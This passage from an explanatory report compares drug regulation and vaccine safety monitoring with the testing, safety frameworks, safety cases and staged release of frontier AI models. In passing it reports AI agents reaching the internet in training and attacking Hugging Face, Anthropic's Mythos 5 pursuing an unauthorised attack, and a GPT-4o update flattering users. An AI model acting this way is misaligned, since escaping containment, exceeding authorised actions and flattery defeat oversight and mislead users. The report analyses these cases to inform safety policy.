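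American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the law caused the drop, Peltzman used data from before the law to fit a formula that related the number of new drugs mainly to the size of the market. The formula predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Britain had no such law, so comparing the two countries gives a rough check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

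A fall in the number of new drugs harms patients only if some of the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman estimated that the benefits patients lost from good drugs greatly exceeded what they saved on bad ones, and that the net cost was like a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. His formula rests on only 15 yearly observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The formula accounts for that earlier fall, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because formulas fitted to so few years of data often match them.

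Those estimates exclude safety, which Peltzman weighed elsewhere, according to a sympathetic article in the magazine Reason (1973). He compared the cost of delaying a typical breakthrough, such as the use of streptomycin against tuberculosis, with the benefit of preventing a typical disaster, such as thalidomide, through two more years of testing. He put the cost at around $1 billion and the benefit at $100 million, and considered the breakthrough at least as likely as the disaster. On those figures, the extra testing would be worthwhile only if disasters were at least ten times as frequent, or ten times as costly, as he assumed. The conclusion depends on a dollar value for deaths and injured children, and on events so rare that Peltzman declined to give an annual total.

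Later research suggests that no single level of caution suits every drug. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* compares the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work with the harm of rejecting one that does. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the study found that a limit of 27.9% would do the least expected harm. It found the usual 2.5% too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

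This kind of calculation helps with known hazards. It can't include a harm that nobody has thought of, so it will tend to favour speed unless someone adds an allowance for surprises. A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and delay too long. Patients harmed by a delay are as hard to identify as patients saved by testing, and the regulator will probably hear more about a dangerous drug it approved than a good one it held back.

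### Who tests frontier models

Developers still do most of the testing of frontier models themselves, but by late 2026 several governments were testing them too. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, does this testing. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do when it is less likely to refuse. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, where testers may use information about weapons that a company's staff can't see.

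CAISI is not a regulator and can't forbid a release. Nor can the US government forbid one through its tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, which the White House finalised in August 2026 after an executive order in June. Companies can choose whether to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on the cooperation of developers, and none of the largest are British. In September 2026, reporters learned that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to the Indian Express. Ministers did not confirm that the institute had lost access more widely. In October, the British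 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Outside testers also have little time. AISI had about two months with ChatGPT Agent before its release, whereas an FDA reviewer has 10 months for an ordinary drug and starts with the results of trials that took years.

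Independent testers seem likely to find things that a company misses, because they don't share its assumptions and a delayed launch doesn't threaten their jobs. AISI argued in 2024 that government testers can also draw on national security expertise. The limited record is encouraging, since AISI and CAISI both found weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards that the company then fixed. But nobody has compared similar teams that had the same model and access and differed only in who employed them. The government testers may have succeeded because they were skilled or because a second team looked, rather than because they were independent.

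One proposal would place outside testers inside the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in June 2026 might have heard about the agents' message board weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, whereas a tester who saw only finished models could not have. But the Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX for the government were also close to the work, and many reported undue pressure, so embedded evaluators will need some protection from their host company.

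Binding rules mostly require companies to publish or explain their own plans. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. For a company earning $10 billion a year, that is less than an hour's revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a particular general-purpose model, but most models can still go on sale without anyone's permission. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It includes external auditors but has no legal force.

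### What published safety frameworks promise

Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks can only be as demanding as those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

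All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging" ones. None commits to a process for finding kinds of risk it has not already listed. Most monitor two to four areas, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Some of the companies' rules for choosing those areas make testing less likely to catch unforeseen risks. OpenAI and Meta consider, among other things, whether a risk is plausible and measurable. Cohere leaves out the danger of AI systems acting or copying themselves beyond human control because it considers research on it still immature. These rules are sensible ways to spend a limited testing budget, but they would exclude nearly any risk that nobody has studied, however serious, because it would be hard to measure and research on it would be immature.

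The frameworks do little to ensure that a warning reaches someone who can act on it. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%. Many use phrases such as "may consider" that let companies leave decisions for later, including whether to pause development.

These scores measure written promises, and companies' actions can be better or worse. OpenAI searches simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and Anthropic's automated auditor has found behaviour that nobody planted, so both do more about unknown risks than their scores reflect. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the document on test results that it had promised in its framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write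 the framework of G42, the company that came third, but they published the reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

The low score on unknown risks still matters, because outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it never promised. OpenAI could stop searching for new misbehaviour without breaking any commitment that Stelling and colleagues found.

### Rare harms after COVID-19 vaccination

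If testing before release can't find every danger, it matters a lot how quickly someone notices the rest. Monitoring systems had an unusually good chance to detect side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines, because so many people were vaccinated within a few months. In the United States, two rare side effects were discovered after authorisation.

| | Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Pfizer and Moderna vaccines |
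|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Blood clots with low platelets | Heart inflammation |
| First authorised | 27 February 2021 | 11 December 2020 |
| Official response | Pause in use, 13 April 2021 | Warning added, 25 June 2021 |
| Days in between | 45 | 196 |
| Reported cases behind the response | 6 | About 1,200 |
| Doses given by then | 6.8 million | 296 million |

American health officials acted after only six cases of clotting because the illness was so distinctive. The patients had an unusual combination of clots in veins that drain the brain and a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. All six were women under 50 who fell ill within two weeks of vaccination. European regulators had already found the same pattern with AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way, so the American officials recognized it.

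Heart inflammation took much longer to confirm. Viruses cause it too, especially in young men, so investigators had to show that there were more cases than usual. Young people had also been among the last to become eligible for the vaccine. Males aged 12 to 29 had about 41 reported cases per million second doses, compared with about 2 per million among older men. Most patients recovered quickly, and the CDC kept recommending the vaccines because it estimated that, even in this group, they prevented many more hospital admissions than they caused.

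The trials had little chance of settling either question. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its main trial. Even if all of them had been young men, the expected number of cases of heart inflammation would have been less than one. Johnson & Johnson's trial vaccinated a similar number, and at the rate officials later estimated, about 3 per million doses, it had roughly a 7% chance of including a case of the clotting disorder. One vaccinated man did develop it. The company paused the trial and resumed it after finding no clear link to the vaccine, which was a reasonable conclusion from a single case.

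The first estimate of a new risk may well be too low. The first count was six cases in 6.8 million doses, or about 0.9 per million. When the pause ended ten days later, there were 15 cases in about 8 million doses, or 1.9 per million, and by early 2022 the rate was above 3 per million. Doctors had learned what to look for, and some patients who had already been vaccinated fell ill or were diagnosed later. In May 2022, after nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take another one.

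Doctors all over the world watched for harm from the COVID-19 vaccines. Few products get this much attention, and most harmful reactions to ordinary drugs probably go unreported. The vaccines show that monitoring can work very well when a country puts great effort into it, but also that many people receive a product before even an excellent system detects harm.

### Monitoring AI models and the use of safety cases

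An AI company can in principle monitor its products better than a drug regulator can, because it can have software read its models' conversations and reasoning as they happen instead of waiting for a doctor to file a report. If OpenAI's estimate for its newer monitoring system is right, the system would have raised an alert about ten days before staff connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face, though the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

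A safety case can help with that last problem, because it states in advance what has to be true for a system to be safe enough. Stelling and colleagues describe the kinds of argument that developers usually rely on:

- An inability argument claims that the model lacks the skills to cause the harm.
- A control argument claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had the skills.
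- An alignment argument claims that the model is unlikely to try.

Different evidence would undermine each argument. One successful cyberattack by a model refutes an inability argument about cyberattacks, but it does not refute a control argument if the attack took place in a sealed test environment.

The safety of OpenAI's security tests in July 2026 depended on controlling the agents, so a written safety case would have included the claim that no agent could reach the internet. Staff had seen agents do so in training in late May. That would have contradicted the claim and given them a reason to stop and rewrite the safety case, instead of having to judge each alert as it came. With a safety case, people can check whether the reason for thinking a system safe still holds, whereas without one they tend to ask how bad the latest incident was.

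A safety case works best for dangers that someone can link to an assumption written in it, and it can miss others. It would probably not have included the claim that agents working on separate tasks couldn't pool their discoveries, because OpenAI had not planned for that possibility. A company that writes its own safety case also has a motive to find it convincing.

### Staged release in numbers

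Staged release can limit the harm from a danger that testers missed, but how much depends on how common the harm is.

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with an AI model, and that one in 100,000 of them causes some serious harm. That makes 100 cases a day. One case in ten leads to a report, the company needs 50 reports before it recognises the problem, and it then takes three days to fix. If the company releases the model to everyone, it gets 10 reports a day and raises the alarm after five days and 500 cases. Another 300 cases occur during the repair, for a total of 800 in eight days. In general,

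total cases = reports needed / share of cases reported + cases per day × days to fix

The size of the release affects only the second part.

| Share of conversations using the new model | Cases per day | Days until alarm | Total cases | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 5 | 800 | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 | 530 | 53 |
| 1% | 1 | 500 | 503 | 503 |

Releasing the model to 1% of users prevents 297 cases, but the company takes more than 16 months to discover the problem. Releasing it to 10% prevents most of those cases, and the company discovers the problem in about a tenth of the time. Better reporting would help even more. If half of all cases led to a report, the company could release the model to everyone and have only 400 cases, all within four days.

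In practice, no company would keep a model at 1% for 16 months. A company that waited two weeks could expect about 14 cases and one or two reports, with a 25% chance of no reports. It would see nothing alarming, release the model to everyone and still end up with about 800 cases. A short trial with few users therefore reveals little about rare harms, for the same reason that a small clinical trial does.

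Staged release is far more effective against common faults. If the harm occurred in one conversation in 1,000, a full release would cause 10,000 cases a day. The alarm would come after little more than an hour, but about 30,000 more cases would occur before the company fixed the problem. A release to 1% of users would produce 800 cases in total, a reduction of 97%. The GPT-4o update flattered users so openly that people complained within days. This fault seems to have been common, so a staged release with a good way of collecting complaints might have contained it.

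The calculation uses averages, treats every case as equally bad, and assumes that the first users resemble the rest. Companies often release first to enthusiasts or paying customers, who may be less likely than other people to suffer or cause some kinds of harm.

### Harms that monitoring comes too late for

The example above also assumes that cases arrive one at a time, soon after use, and that the company can fix the problem. Monitoring fails when any of these assumptions is wrong.

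A sudden catastrophe gives no chance to learn from smaller cases. If a model helped one person start an epidemic, the first report would come after the harm was done, so a rule that requires 50 reports before action would be useless. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about AI as a whole. Aviation became safe largely because engineers learned from successive accidents, but that isn't possible if a single accident could be irreversible or global.

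When a harm is delayed, reports of it arrive only after many more people have used the product. If a million people start using a product each month and the harm takes two years to appear, about 24 million will have started before anyone falls ill. A longer first stage could prevent this, but it would have to last as long as the delay, which nobody knows in advance if the harm is unforeseen.

For other products, people may see the harm but be unable to stop it. Australia's cane toads are an example, and a gene drive could be another. An AI model can be equally hard to recall if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make people switch to it.

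Developers of such open-weight models therefore have to build in protection before release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for protein models and left other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct that kind of weakness when it appears, but one that has published the weights cannot, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release.

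David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Expert testing is meant to reveal the harm sooner, and staged release to keep change easy for longer. Collingridge doubted that people could foresee enough, and recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct. On that view, a model that a company can switch off may be a better choice than a more useful one that it can't, even if both pass the same tests.

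AI can now cause harm before release, while a company is still building or testing a model, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Yet all of these arrangements treat release as the point when danger begins. Independent testers face the same problem. In October 2026, AISI published an investigation into an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an attack that nobody had authorised. The same month, it published its views on best practice in developing frontier models, a stage that most release rules don't cover. California's law is a partial exception, since it requires a developer's framework to cover models that the company uses only internally.
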